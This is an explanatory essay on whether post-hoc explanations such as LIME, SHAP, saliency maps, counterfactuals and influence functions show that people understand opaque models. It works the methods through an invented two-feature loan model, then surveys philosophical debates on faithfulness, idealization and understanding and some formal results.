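# Do post-hoc explanations show that people understand opaque AI models?

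## What post-hoc explanations are and what they are asked to show

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's output that a separate procedure produces after the model has been trained. It may be a score for each input, a heatmap over a picture, a changed version of a rejected application that would have succeeded, a similar past case or a few sentences of text. People want these explanations because many of the models that banks, hospitals and courts rely on are opaque, meaning that a person cannot follow how the model gets from an input to an output even if they can see every number in it. Deep neural networks are the usual example, since they pass the input through many layers of arithmetic that can use billions of learned numbers, called weights. People hope that explanations will let users and overseers understand opaque models.

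Some models need no such help. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes one that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. It consists of three if-then rules about age and past crimes, and it is as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial model in wide use in US courts that takes more than 130 inputs. Anyone can apply the three rules by hand and see why they gave the answer they gave. "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself," as Lundberg and Lee (2017) put it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. For an opaque model they substitute a second, simpler model that approximates the first, and that approximation is the explanation. (Rudin's term "black box" also covers models that a company keeps secret. Secrecy is a separate problem: the company could end it by publishing the model,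 whereas publishing a deep network's weights would leave it as hard to follow as before.)

Most well-known methods are local, meaning they explain a single decision rather than the model's overall behaviour. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, sorts the explanations most common in decision support into feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples. Heatmaps over images are a kind of feature attribution. Readers learn quite different things from each type, which is easiest to see by explaining the same decision with all three.

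### One refused loan

Suppose a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 a year and owes £10,000. A model gives every application a score, and the bank lends at 50 or above. A real credit model would take far more inputs. This invented one takes two, so that it is possible to check each explanation against what the model actually computes:

score = 20 + income − debt × (90 − income) / 30

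Income and debt are in thousands of pounds. Debt costs someone on £30,000 two points per thousand, but someone on £60,000 only one. Suppose also that the bank's customers fall into four equally common groups, with these scores:

| | Owes £10,000 | Owes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Earns £30,000 | 30 | 50 |
| Earns £60,000 | 70 | 80 |

The applicant cannot see the formula or the table, and knows only that the score was 30.

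### Feature attribution: LIME and SHAP

A feature attribution gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to the output. One of the best-known methods is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* It needs no access to the inside of the model, only the ability to send in inputs and collect outputs. The procedure generates many variations of the original input, records the model's output for each, weights each variation by its closeness to the original, and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the weighted results. In symbols, the explanation is

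$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where *f* is the opaque model, *g* a candidate simple model, and π the closeness weights. The term *L* measures how badly *g* matches *f* on the variations, and Ω penalises complexity, for instance by capping the number of features that *g* may use.

In the original paper, the variations switch words or patches of an image on and off, but for a loan it is more natural to vary the numbers. With variations spread evenly around the applicant, the fitted line adds about 1.33 points for each extra £1,000 of income and subtracts 2 for each extra £1,000 of debt. The line describes how the score behaves close to this applicant, but it is very easy to misread as the bank's rule. For someone earning £60,000 with no debt, the line predicts a score of 90, while the model gives 80.

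Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a locally faithful explanation need not hold globally, and that if the model is highly nonlinear even near the input, no faithful linear explanation may exist at all. To show what the method can do, they trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. Its 94% accuracy on held-out data gave no sign of a problem, but LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

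SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), Lundberg and Lee's method, starts from a different question: how should we divide up the gap between this applicant's score and the average score? Their answer comes from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value splits a joint payoff among players by what each one adds on joining, averaged over every order in which they could join. For feature *i*,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

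*F* is the set of all features and *S* is any group of them that leaves out *i*. The quantity *v*(*S*) is the model's average output when the features in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest vary as they do among customers. With two features, *S* is either empty or holds the other feature, and the fraction equals ½ both times. Four averages from the table are enough:

- nothing fixed: (30 + 50 + 70 + 80) / 4 = 57.5
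- income fixed at £30,000: (30 + 50) / 2 = 40
- debt fixed at £10,000: (30 + 70) / 2 = 50
- both fixed: 30

Income therefore gets ½ × [(40 − 57.5) + (30 − 50)] = −18.75, and debt gets ½ × [(50 − 57.5) + (30 − 40)] = −8.75. They sum to −27.5, the change from the average of 57.5 to 30. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They prove that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with this property and two others: an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's score never drops when the model changes to give that feature a larger effect.

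Clearing the debt would raise the applicant's score to 50, and the bank would lend. Debt's SHAP value of −8.75 could wrongly suggest that clearing it would add only 8.75 points, for a total of 38.75 and another refusal. The value is calculated correctly, but it compares the applicant with the average customer and doesn't predict the effect of a change. It also depends on who the customers are. If every customer earned £30,000, income's SHAP value would be zero, even with the same model and the same applicant. SHAP also attributes more of the refusal to income than to debt, while LIME gives debt the larger weight per thousand pounds. Both results are correct, but they measure different things that people call importance.

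### Saliency maps: gradients and Grad-CAM

Now suppose the application includes a photograph of the house offered as security, and a neural network scores the photograph for the class "poor security". A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image, drawn as a heatmap over the pixels. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed their maps from the gradient, which is the rate at which the class score would change if a given pixel changed very slightly. One backward pass through the network gives this rate for every pixel. They then took the absolute values and, for colour images, kept the largest among each pixel's colour channels.

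A bright pixel thus marks a place where a tiny change would move the score a lot, in one direction or the other. Applied to the two-number loan model, the calculation gives 1.33 for income and 2 for debt. Debt would glow brighter, with nothing to show that it counts against the applicant and income in favour. (These are also LIME's numbers, which is no accident. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, class LIME among the variants of the gradient.)

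Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works on a coarser scale. The last convolutional layer of an image network holds a stack of small grids, called feature maps, each of which records where in the picture some visual pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of a grid and averages these gradients into one weight for that grid. It then adds up the grids, each multiplied by its weight, and sets any negative totals to zero. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, this produces a map of 14 by 14 cells, which they stretch over the image. They preferred this method because finer, pixel-level gradient pictures came out nearly identical for "cat" and "dog" in a photo containing both animals, while Grad-CAM highlighted the cat for one and the dog for the other.

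If the heatmap for the house is warm over the roof, patterns that raise the "poor security" score are active in that region. The map doesn't show what those patterns are. Most people would conclude that the network had detected a damaged roof, but it could as well be responding to the colour of the tiles or to an estate agent's watermark over them. Rudin makes this point with two attention heatmaps for one photograph of a dog, which look essentially the same even though the first is for the class "Siberian husky" and the second is for "transverse flute".

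### Counterfactuals: the smallest change that flips the decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wanted explanations to give people something they could act on. In their example, a lender refuses a loan to someone earning £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. The invented bank model would also approve the loan at £45,000 with the debt unchanged, because the score would be exactly 50.

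To find such a case, they search for a changed input *x′* that reaches a target output *y′* while staying as close as possible to the original:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises distance. The search repeats with larger and larger λ until the output is close enough to the target. To measure the distance *d*, Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes to the features after dividing each by its median absolute deviation, a measure of how much that feature typically varies. Among the bank's customers, the deviation is £15,000 for income and £5,000 for debt. A £15,000 rise in income therefore counts as 1 and paying off the £10,000 debt counts as 2, so the explanation is "earn £45,000". If distance were measured in pounds instead, paying off the debt would be the smaller change,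 so which alternative is "closest" depends on a measure that somebody chose before the applicant applied.

Wachter and colleagues ran into this problem. They trained a small network of 941 weights to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, then searched for what would have to change for each student to get an average prediction. With a plain squared distance, the search returned fractional values for race. When they restricted race to the two recorded categories, it returned a grade-point average of 8.4. Rescaling each feature by its spread brought the grades into a sensible range.

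A counterfactual shows the applicant that this one change, with everything else held constant, would have flipped the decision. It leaves out the debt, so an applicant could conclude that the debt played no part. Wachter and colleagues warn against this inference in the case of race. A counterfactual that changes a person's race shows that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant. A counterfactual also may not hold next year, when the bank may have a new model.

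### Examples: nearest cases and influence functions

An example-based explanation points to other cases. The simplest version shows the applicant the nearest ones, such as a past customer who earned £31,000, owed £9,000 and was also refused. This shows only that the two applications are close on some measure of distance and got the same answer. That measure may have nothing to do with how the model computes its score, even though the explanation sounds as if the bank had used the earlier case as a precedent.

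Influence functions, a technique from statistics that Koh and Liang (2017) adapted to machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, tie the example to the model's training. They ask how the prediction would change if a particular training case had never been in the data. Retraining the model once for every case would take far too long. Koh and Liang instead estimate what happens when the case gets slightly more weight, and extrapolate from there to removal. The influence of training case *z* on the model's loss (its error) for a new case is

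$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

The rightmost term, ∇*L*(*z*), is the direction in which the training case pulls the model's weights. *H*⁻¹ accounts for how strongly the rest of the data resists that pull, and the remaining gradient converts the resulting shift in the weights into a change in error on the new case. Multiplying the result by −1/*n*, where *n* is the number of training cases, gives the estimated effect of removing the training case.

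The results can look nothing like nearest neighbours. Cases that the model fits badly get extra influence, so the past loan that did most to lower this applicant's score might belong to a well-paid customer who unexpectedly defaulted. In one of Koh and Liang's tests on handwritten digits, some training images of a 7 made the model less likely to classify another 7 as a 7. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) defines the sign of the scores for readability, so that removing a case with a positive score should lower the model's confidence in its prediction, and removing one with a negative score should raise it.

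For a simple digit classifier, Koh and Liang's estimates closely matched the results of actually removing cases and retraining. But the derivation assumes a smooth error surface with a single lowest point, which deep networks do not have, so the scores are rougher approximations for them. Even an accurate score concerns only the removal of one case with all the others left in place, which is a much smaller claim than telling an applicant, "This old loan is why you were refused."

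### Faithfulness, plausibility and understanding

Some of these misreadings come from explanations that match the model, so it helps to distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what drives the model, and plausibility is how convincing it seems to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers on language models kept conflating the two. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) explains that an explanation can be convincing whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the model was right. "Your employment history is too short" is a highly plausible reason for refusing a loan, but it is unfaithful to the invented bank model, which does not use employment history as an input. An explanation that the newsgroup classifier relies on the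 word "Posting" sounds absurd but is faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. Rudin gives an example, also from criminal justice, of how such an explanation could arise. A model might predict rearrest from age and criminal record without using race. Because race is correlated with both, a second model built to explain the first could reproduce most of its predictions with a rule about race, which would be the wrong explanation for them.

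Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people's ratings can't establish whether an explanation is faithful, because raters who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They also argue that better decisions don't establish faithfulness, using a made-up system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the more sensible-looking highlights and would make fewer mistakes, even though none of the highlights showed how the model reached its answer. Because an approximation always loses something, Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful, and they prefer to ask how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs. They apply the same standard to models described as "inherently interpretable", since that claim also has to be checked.

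Understanding is a state of the person who receives the explanation. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) defines an explanation as information that contributes to someone's understanding of a thing, in a context and for a goal, and argues that the definition should also require the information to be correct. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) divides understanding into comprehension, or knowing that something is so, and enabledness, or knowing how to do something. It says that either can be shallow or deep, and that an explanation may leave only a false impression of understanding. *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) takes the most practical view of the three and describes understanding in terms of human abilities.

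That practical emphasis matters because the feeling of understanding is much easier to measure. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) developed a questionnaire to measure explanation satisfaction, which they define as the degree to which users *feel* that they understand the system. People rate statements such as "This explanation of how the [software, algorithm, tool] works seems complete." When eight volunteers used it to rate explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control, they gave the good ones an average of 42.75 and the deliberately bad ones 30, so the scale seems to partly reflect quality. But no item checks whether the user understands the system correctly, and Hoffman and colleagues treat users' mental models and their performance as separate measures.

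### Three links between an explanation and understanding

Hoffman and colleagues hypothesize that good explanations give users a better mental model of the system, which in turn leads to better performance and well-placed trust. *Explainability as a Requirement for Hardware* (2023) adopts much the same sequence, in which information leads to understanding, and understanding to whatever the person wanted it for. For an explanation to be evidence that a person understands a model, then, three conditions have to be met. The explanation must match the model, and the person must understand the explanation without adding to it. The person must also be able to demonstrate that understanding, for example by predicting the model's output on a new case (a test known as forward simulation), catching one of its errors, or identifying what would change a decision.

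The refused applicant shows how the chain can break in the middle. The SHAP scores matched the model exactly, and the applicant may have found them perfectly clear. But when asked what the score would be without the debt, the applicant says 38.75, while the model gives 50. Asking "do you understand?" would have missed this, especially since people tend to overrate their grasp of how things work, a habit called the illusion of explanatory depth. Success at a task can't stand in for the whole chain either, because the users of Jacovi and Goldberg's punctuation system would do well using an explanation that had nothing to do with the model.

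Haag observes that people are still responsible for what an AI system does. An overseer who misunderstands the model is badly placed to prevent its mistakes or to account for them afterwards. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand it, and their own responsibility for it, well enough to answer for its effects.

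## Philosophical arguments about whether an approximate explanation can give understanding

An explanation has to match a model to show that anyone understands the model, but almost no post-hoc explanation matches completely. Some philosophers think an explanation that gets a model partly wrong gives only a false sense of understanding. Others reply that physicists and economists regularly use theories they know to be false, and still understand gases and inflation better than people who have never heard of those theories. Knowing what each side means by understanding helps in judging between them.

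### What it takes to understand a decision

Knowing why something happened is less than understanding why. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, describes someone who has often heard that greenhouse gases are warming the planet but has never thought about how. This person knows why the planet is warming, but couldn't say what an eruption the size of Krakatoa would do to temperatures, or what would happen if all human activity stopped. For Páez, understanding why includes being able to answer such what-if questions. An applicant who hears that the bank refused the loan because of debt is in the same position if they can't say whether halving the debt would have been enough. (In the invented bank model it would not. The score would rise from 30 to 40, still short of 50.)

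Objectual understanding is understanding of a whole system or subject, including how its parts depend on one another. For the bank model, it would include seeing that the same debt costs a low earner more points than a high earner. Páez follows the philosopher Stephen Grimm in arguing that understanding why is objectual understanding on a small scale, since people answer what-if questions by drawing on what they know of the larger system. If that is right, understanding a single decision requires understanding at least some of the model behind it, and a list of feature scores may not be enough.

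People can also understand something functionally, which means knowing what it is for and what it does, but not how it works. Someone understands an alarm clock's beep functionally if they know that its owner wanted to wake up at that time, but not that a circuit has connected the buzzer to the power supply. Páez thinks that methods like LIME give this kind of understanding of a model, because they relate inputs to outputs and ignore the computation in between, but he considers it too little. Users who change the inputs and observe the outputs can form rules of thumb, but these rest on a few trials, and settling for them amounts to trusting the model like an oracle.

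Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, proposes that people understand why a decision was made if they accept an explanation that contains information about the causal patterns behind it, and if they can exploit and manipulate that information. A causal pattern is a regular effect of changing one thing while holding the others fixed. Fleisher treats these conditions as sufficient for understanding but leaves room for other ways to understand. His account is close to the abilities-based view of Speith and colleagues. It also explains why the applicant wrongly expected a score of 38.75 after clearing the debt, since the applicant had accepted a correct attribution but could not use it.

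### Why feeling that one understands is weak evidence

None of these accounts includes the feeling of understanding. Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, argues that this feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation, although scientists and laypeople both treat it as a sign of one. He attributes the feeling partly to two well-documented psychological biases, overconfidence and hindsight bias. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think one would have expected an outcome that one already knows.

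Hindsight is a particular risk with post-hoc explanations, because the reader already knows the decision when the explanation arrives. A reader who sees "refused" beside "high debt" can easily feel that the refusal was predictable, and still be unable to predict the next one. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding*, drawing on experiments by the psychologist Frank Keil and colleagues, argues that scientists, like other people, overestimate how detailed and coherent their understanding is.

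Feeling that one understands can't establish whether a particular person understands a particular model, though Trout's claim allows for some correlation between the feeling and actual understanding, and Hoffman and colleagues' volunteers did rate good explanations above bad ones. *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* contrasts Trout, who thinks understanding is an objective property of a person, with the philosopher Henk de Regt, who thinks it varies with context. Despite this disagreement, both look at what people can do, such as answering questions and making predictions.

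### Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong

Rudin argues against post-hoc explanations on the grounds that any explanation that is needed must differ from the model somewhere. If an explanation reproduced everything the opaque model computes, people could use the explanation instead, since they can follow it, and there would be nothing opaque left to explain. Rudin adds that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and that users who don't know whether theirs is one of those cases can't trust the explanation or the model.

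This argument works best against explanations that stand in for the whole model. A statement about a model can be incomplete without being false. For example, the statement that the invented bank model would have approved the applicant at £45,000 is exactly true, although nobody could reconstruct the formula from it. Anyone who can run both a model and its stand-in can also easily find disagreements by comparing their outputs on the case in question.

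Rudin also argues that a stand-in can match a model's answers while using different features, and this point is harder to answer. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica overlooked this when it fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin considers it quite possible that COMPAS uses only features correlated with race.

An explanation can also leave out a feature that the model does use. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, divide features into those that users want a model to rely on, those they don't mind and those they want to prohibit. They prove that an explanation can have perfect fidelity, meaning that its outputs always match the model's, and still be misleading. This can happen when permitted features contain enough information to reconstruct a prohibited one. If postcodes reveal race closely enough,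 for example, an explanation that mentions only postcodes can match a model that uses race. The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are.

Rudin would rather call these explanations "summaries of predictions", and would prefer even more that people use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. How much accuracy they would lose by doing so varies. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and being able to interpret the results helped the team find errors in the data and improve the predictions. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) found lower accuracy with an interpretable model. Its opaque model scored 0.917 on AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An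 interpretable model that adds up one curve per feature scored 0.900. The paper also turned explanations of the opaque model back into a predictor, which lost little of the opaque model's accuracy. This is useful to anyone who wants to keep the extra accuracy, but the paper acknowledges that a predictor can do well with the wrong features.

### Understanding through falsehoods

If understanding is factive, meaning that the account a person grasps must be true, then an explanation that misdescribes a model seems unable to give understanding of it. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard supports the factive view with the example of someone who believes that vandals burned down their house when the cause was faulty wiring. That person doesn't understand why the house burned down. Páez answers with the example of an engineer who uses Newton's physics to work out why a bridge collapsed. Newton's theory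 is strictly false, but it would be odd to conclude that the engineer can't understand the collapse.

Moderate factivists can accept both examples, because they require only the central claims to be true. Vandalism is the central claim in the story about the fire, whereas Newton's errors are far too small to matter to a bridge. The philosopher Catherine Elgin goes further and rejects the truth requirement. Elgin calls a model "true enough" if it is roughly right, or if it goes wrong only in respects or cases that don't matter for the purpose at hand. A subway map distorts the distances between stations and the tunnel routes, which makes it easier for passengers to use, but it still has to get the lines, stations and interchanges right.

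Páez thinks that a complete and true causal explanation of a deep network's decisions is impossible, so if understanding required strictly true explanations, no one could understand those decisions at all. He recommends simplified models of the network that are as faithful as possible and completely open about their limits. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for fake-review detection, describes the same tension in practice, where designers choose between faithful explanations that no one can use and user-friendly stories that have little to do with what the model did.

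Fleisher makes the most detailed case that approximations can give understanding. He starts by putting the criticisms of Rudin and others into what he considers their best form, which he calls the rationalization objection:

1. The explanation computes a different function from the opaque model.
2. It sometimes gives different outputs from the opaque model.
3. An explanation that differs in both of these ways probably doesn't provide a significant degree of understanding.

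Post-hoc explanations would then provide little understanding. Fleisher accepts that they differ from the model in both ways but denies that this prevents understanding, because the same is true of idealized scientific models, which misrepresent their subject on purpose. The ideal gas law treats gas molecules as if they never interacted. They do interact, but where the law works well, the interactions barely affect the pressure or volume. Leaving them out simplifies the law and lets a competent reader infer that they can be ignored. Biologists use a less realistic model to explain why vampire bats share blood with neighbours that have failed to feed. It assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Neither assumption is true of bats, but the model leaves out enough detail to show how bats benefit over time from returning favours.

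Fleisher finds the same benefits in LIME. It replaces a complicated function with a linear one, greys out the parts of an image that made no important difference, and focuses on small changes, which people are most likely to be able to make. In a well-known demonstration, LIME showed that a classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. On an ability-based account, someone who learns this has understood something, because they can predict that a husky in the snow may be classified as a wolf, even though the classifier computes nothing like LIME's linear equation.

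One good example is enough to refute the claim that no approximation can give understanding, but it gives much less support to any particular explanation. Fleisher acknowledges this. He notes that LIME and SHAP can disagree about which features mattered, that adversaries can fool some methods, and that successful uses may currently be rare. Defenders of idealization also disagree about LIME. Fleisher uses it as his main example of an idealized model, while Páez counts it among the methods that leave the black box closed.

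### Useful idealizations and deceptive ones

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that being false does not by itself disqualify an explanation, and asks which falsehoods are harmless. She contrasts the gas law with a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021. To save computation, the modellers assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms spread much further. This shifted blame for the pollution from highways to farms, and the modellers later removed the simplification.

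Sullivan borrows a theory of the difference from the philosopher Michael Strevens. An idealization succeeds if it distorts only things that make no difference to the result. Interactions between molecules make almost no difference to the pressure of a thin, hot gas, but the distance that road pollution travels makes a large difference to who caused it. To apply this to explanations, she proposes some tests. Let *b* be the opaque model and *e* the explanation model. The strictest test, which she calls "map", requires the same output for every input:

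$$\forall x\;\; b(x) = e(x)$$

The test she calls "elimination" checks the features instead. If *X* is the full set of input features and *I* the set that the explanation treats as irrelevant, then removing any group *Y* of those irrelevant features must leave the decision unchanged:

$$\forall Y \subset I\;\; b(X - Y) = b(X)$$

Either test can be loosened so that it only has to hold with a probability above some threshold. Sullivan thinks this could be good enough for a developer looking for bugs, but not for users who want the actual reason for a decision rather than just the most probable one.

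In the refused loan example, the applicant might take the counterfactual about earning £45,000 to mean that debt was irrelevant. This reading fails the elimination test, because clearing the debt would also have reversed the decision. LIME's line passes that test because it gives weight to both income and debt. It also agrees with the bank's decision for all four groups of customers. But it fails the map test, because for someone who earns £60,000 and owes £25,000, the line gives a score of 40 and a refusal, while the model gives 55 and a loan.

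Sullivan concludes that LIME, SHAP and counterfactual methods often fail as idealizations of this kind. For the map test, she cites an experiment in which the best method reached only about 85% agreement with the opaque model, and LIME often did worse. She knows of no experiment that directly tests elimination, so the evidence there is indirect: researchers have built models for which LIME and SHAP hid the most important feature. That shows what can happen when someone sets out to fool these methods, which is different from how often they fail in ordinary use. The map test is also a harsh standard for LIME, which promises accuracy only near one input. (Sullivan acknowledges that explanations could succeed as a different kind of idealization. Developers might combine LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals, for instance, as chemists use incompatible models of the same bond, but someone would have to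 decide how to weigh conflicting answers, and ordinary users might just be confused.)

The comparison with the gas law is weakest in what it assumes about the audience. People who use the law generally know enough physics to know where it stops working. Páez thinks users of simplified models of AI systems should likewise know where those models are reliable. A developer who has read the LIME paper may meet that condition. The loan applicant almost certainly doesn't, and a bar chart of feature weights doesn't show where the linear approximation stops matching the model. The same approximation can therefore give a developer understanding and mislead an applicant.

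Whether an idealization is harmless also depends on its purpose. Suppose the applicant finds a job paying £45,000 but has to borrow £2,000 for a car to get there. The score comes to 47 and the bank refuses again. The counterfactual, which held the debt at £10,000, was correct about the model but failed as advice because the applicant's income and debt were connected in real life. Sullivan argues that such advice has to reflect causes in the world, which most methods for generating it don't attempt. It may also have to leave out the real reason for a decision, if that reason is something nobody can act on, such as race. She thinks this omission is legitimate only if users know they are getting advice and not an explanation of the model.

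### From understanding the model to understanding the world

Scientists often explain a model to learn about what it predicts. A biologist who trains a network to recognise diabetic tissue usually cares more about diabetes than about the network. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) summarises Sullivan's 2022 argument that the main obstacle to learning this way is link uncertainty rather than opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the real phenomenon. With more evidence, the model can go from suggesting how the phenomenon might work to helping explain how it actually works, even if nobody can follow the model's internal computations.

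It is tempting to think that an accurate model and a faithful explanation would supply the missing evidence. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that they can't, however good both are. They write *f* for the phenomenon, *h*\* for the model and *g*\* for the explanation, and draw the relationship as a chain in which each item approximates the one to its left:

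$$f \leftarrow h^* \leftarrow g^*$$

Researchers check reliability by comparing the model's predictions with what happens in the world, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model. Neither check shows whether the model works in the same way as the phenomenon, even when both results are excellent.

Oh and Jin support this with three cases, each harder to detect than the one before. In the easiest, a real case, researchers trained networks to detect a viral lung infection from chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-out data, but saliency maps showed that they relied partly on the edges of the images and on laterality markers, which label the left or right side of the body. The researchers confirmed this by swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image, which changed the output far more than swapping a random patch did. The infected and healthy images had come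 from different sources, so their markers differed too. At new hospitals the networks lost about half their performance. The maps did not distinguish a marker from diseased lung, so people needed to know where the images came from and what radiologists look for to see the problem.

Suppose the misleading feature is how patients are positioned for the X-ray, and sick and healthy patients are positioned differently in every population researchers can test. A network that relies on positioning will then make the same predictions in those populations as one that relies on disease. In general, equally accurate models can rely on different features. More data of the same kind won't distinguish the two networks. An image of a sick patient in a healthy patient's position would, but researchers would have to create it by editing an existing image, or find a ward that positions everyone identically.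 Either way, they would need to know something about the disease or the hospital that they couldn't learn from the network or its explanation.

In the last case, the model matches the phenomenon on every possible input. It may still work differently, just as a pocket calculator and a printed multiplication table can give the same products. If a scientist's perfectly accurate model happens to work as nature does, a faithful explanation of it would lead the scientist to a true belief. But if the model had worked differently, the same evidence would have supported a false belief just as strongly, so Oh and Jin attribute the true belief to luck. One reply is that scientists could build known causes into the model from the start. Oh and Jin agree that this helps, but point out that the scientists would then be recovering causes they had put in themselves, and that the model could still differ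 from nature in any detail they had left open.

The argument is hard to fault, but its scope is narrow. Oh and Jin accept that a reliable model justifies belief in its predictions, and that an explanation can suggest a hypothesis about the world once theory or further evidence makes it worth taking seriously. They also acknowledge that a scientist would not normally announce a mechanism based on a faithful attribution alone. Their conclusion doesn't affect someone who only wants to understand a bank's model, but it matters more for a doctor who might take a heatmap over part of a lung as evidence of disease there.

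Two years earlier, Oh had emphasized what post-hoc explanations can achieve. Oh defends their use in a cycle where explanations suggest hypotheses, experts interpret these using what they already know, and experiments test the results. Oh also proposes "bounded factivity", which means accepting explanations as true within stated limits. The main example is a study of pancreatic tissue from people with type 2 diabetes. Researchers usually focus on the beta cells, which make insulin, but the best-performing model concentrated on alpha cells, delta cells and nerve structures. Explanations of the models also drew attention to fat cells near the islets, the clusters that contain these hormone-producing cells. The team then measured the distances and found that fat cells were significantly closer to the islets in people with diabetes, after controlling for age, sex and body mass index.

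The diabetes study is a good reason to keep using post-hoc explanations in research, and it fits the later argument better than the contrast between the two papers suggests. The team used the explanations to decide where to look, but the evidence came from the measurements, which established only an association. The idea that nearby fat cells disrupt the islets by chemical signalling is still a hypothesis, and a faithful explanation of the model can't confirm it. Oh admits that the argument relies on a single case study and that there is no measurable standard for when an explanation's limits are clear enough.

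Oh replies to Rudin that an interpretable model also only approximates the world, so it is inconsistent to accept one and reject an approximate explanation of an opaque model. This argument has some force for scientists, who face a gap between model and world with either kind of model, although a post-hoc explanation adds a second gap between the explanation and the model. It has no force for an applicant refused by a bank's model. That model made the decision, so if it had been interpretable, the applicant could have learned the actual reasons without any approximation.

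### Whether interpretability is the right goal

Some philosophers doubt that interpretability is worth pursuing. Fleisher cites Krishnan (2020), who argues that research on it may not be useful because there is so little agreement about what "transparent", "interpretable" and "explainable" mean. Fleisher's solution is to define all three by whether the people concerned can understand the model or its decisions. That would clarify the terms, but it doesn't show that people need to understand a model to get what they want from it. For example, someone who wants to know whether a lender discriminates might learn more from testing its decisions on matched applications than from explanations.

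Others think researchers should concentrate on reliability, and some argue that tested reliability can be a basis for responsibility even without understanding. Páez objects that a record of accuracy only describes past data, and that a model can fail without warning when the data change. The case of the X-ray networks partly supports both sides. Testing at new hospitals revealed without an explanation that the networks had got worse, but the saliency maps helped to show why.

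## Mathematical results on what an explanation reveals about a model

Some explanations fail because the user makes a mistake, as the applicant did in expecting a score of 38.75. Theorists can set these failures aside by imagining an ideal user who misreads nothing and draws every conclusion that follows. If even this user learns nothing new about the model, presenting the explanation better won't help anyone else. Several theorems show that the ideal user may learn nothing new from popular methods when the model could be any complicated function. The ideal user can often learn more if they know that the model is simple in some specific way.

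### What an explanation rules out

Günther and colleagues start from what the user already knows. They represent this knowledge as a set *F* of functions that the model might be, such as all functions smooth enough to have a slope everywhere. When the user sees the model's output *f*(*x*₀) for one input *x*₀, they can discard every function that gives a different output there. An explanation *E*(*f*, *x*₀) may let them discard more. That leaves two sets, before and after the explanation:

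$$F_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in F : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}$$

$$F_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in F_{\text{predict}} : E(g, x_0) = E(f, x_0)\}$$

Almost any explanation makes the set a little smaller, but this may be worthless. Decision trees, for example, ask a series of threshold questions about the features and give a fixed output at the end of each path, so their slope is zero nearly everywhere. A user who learns that the slope at *x*₀ is zero can discard only the trees with a threshold exactly at *x*₀, and moving that threshold slightly gives a tree that behaves the same way in practice.

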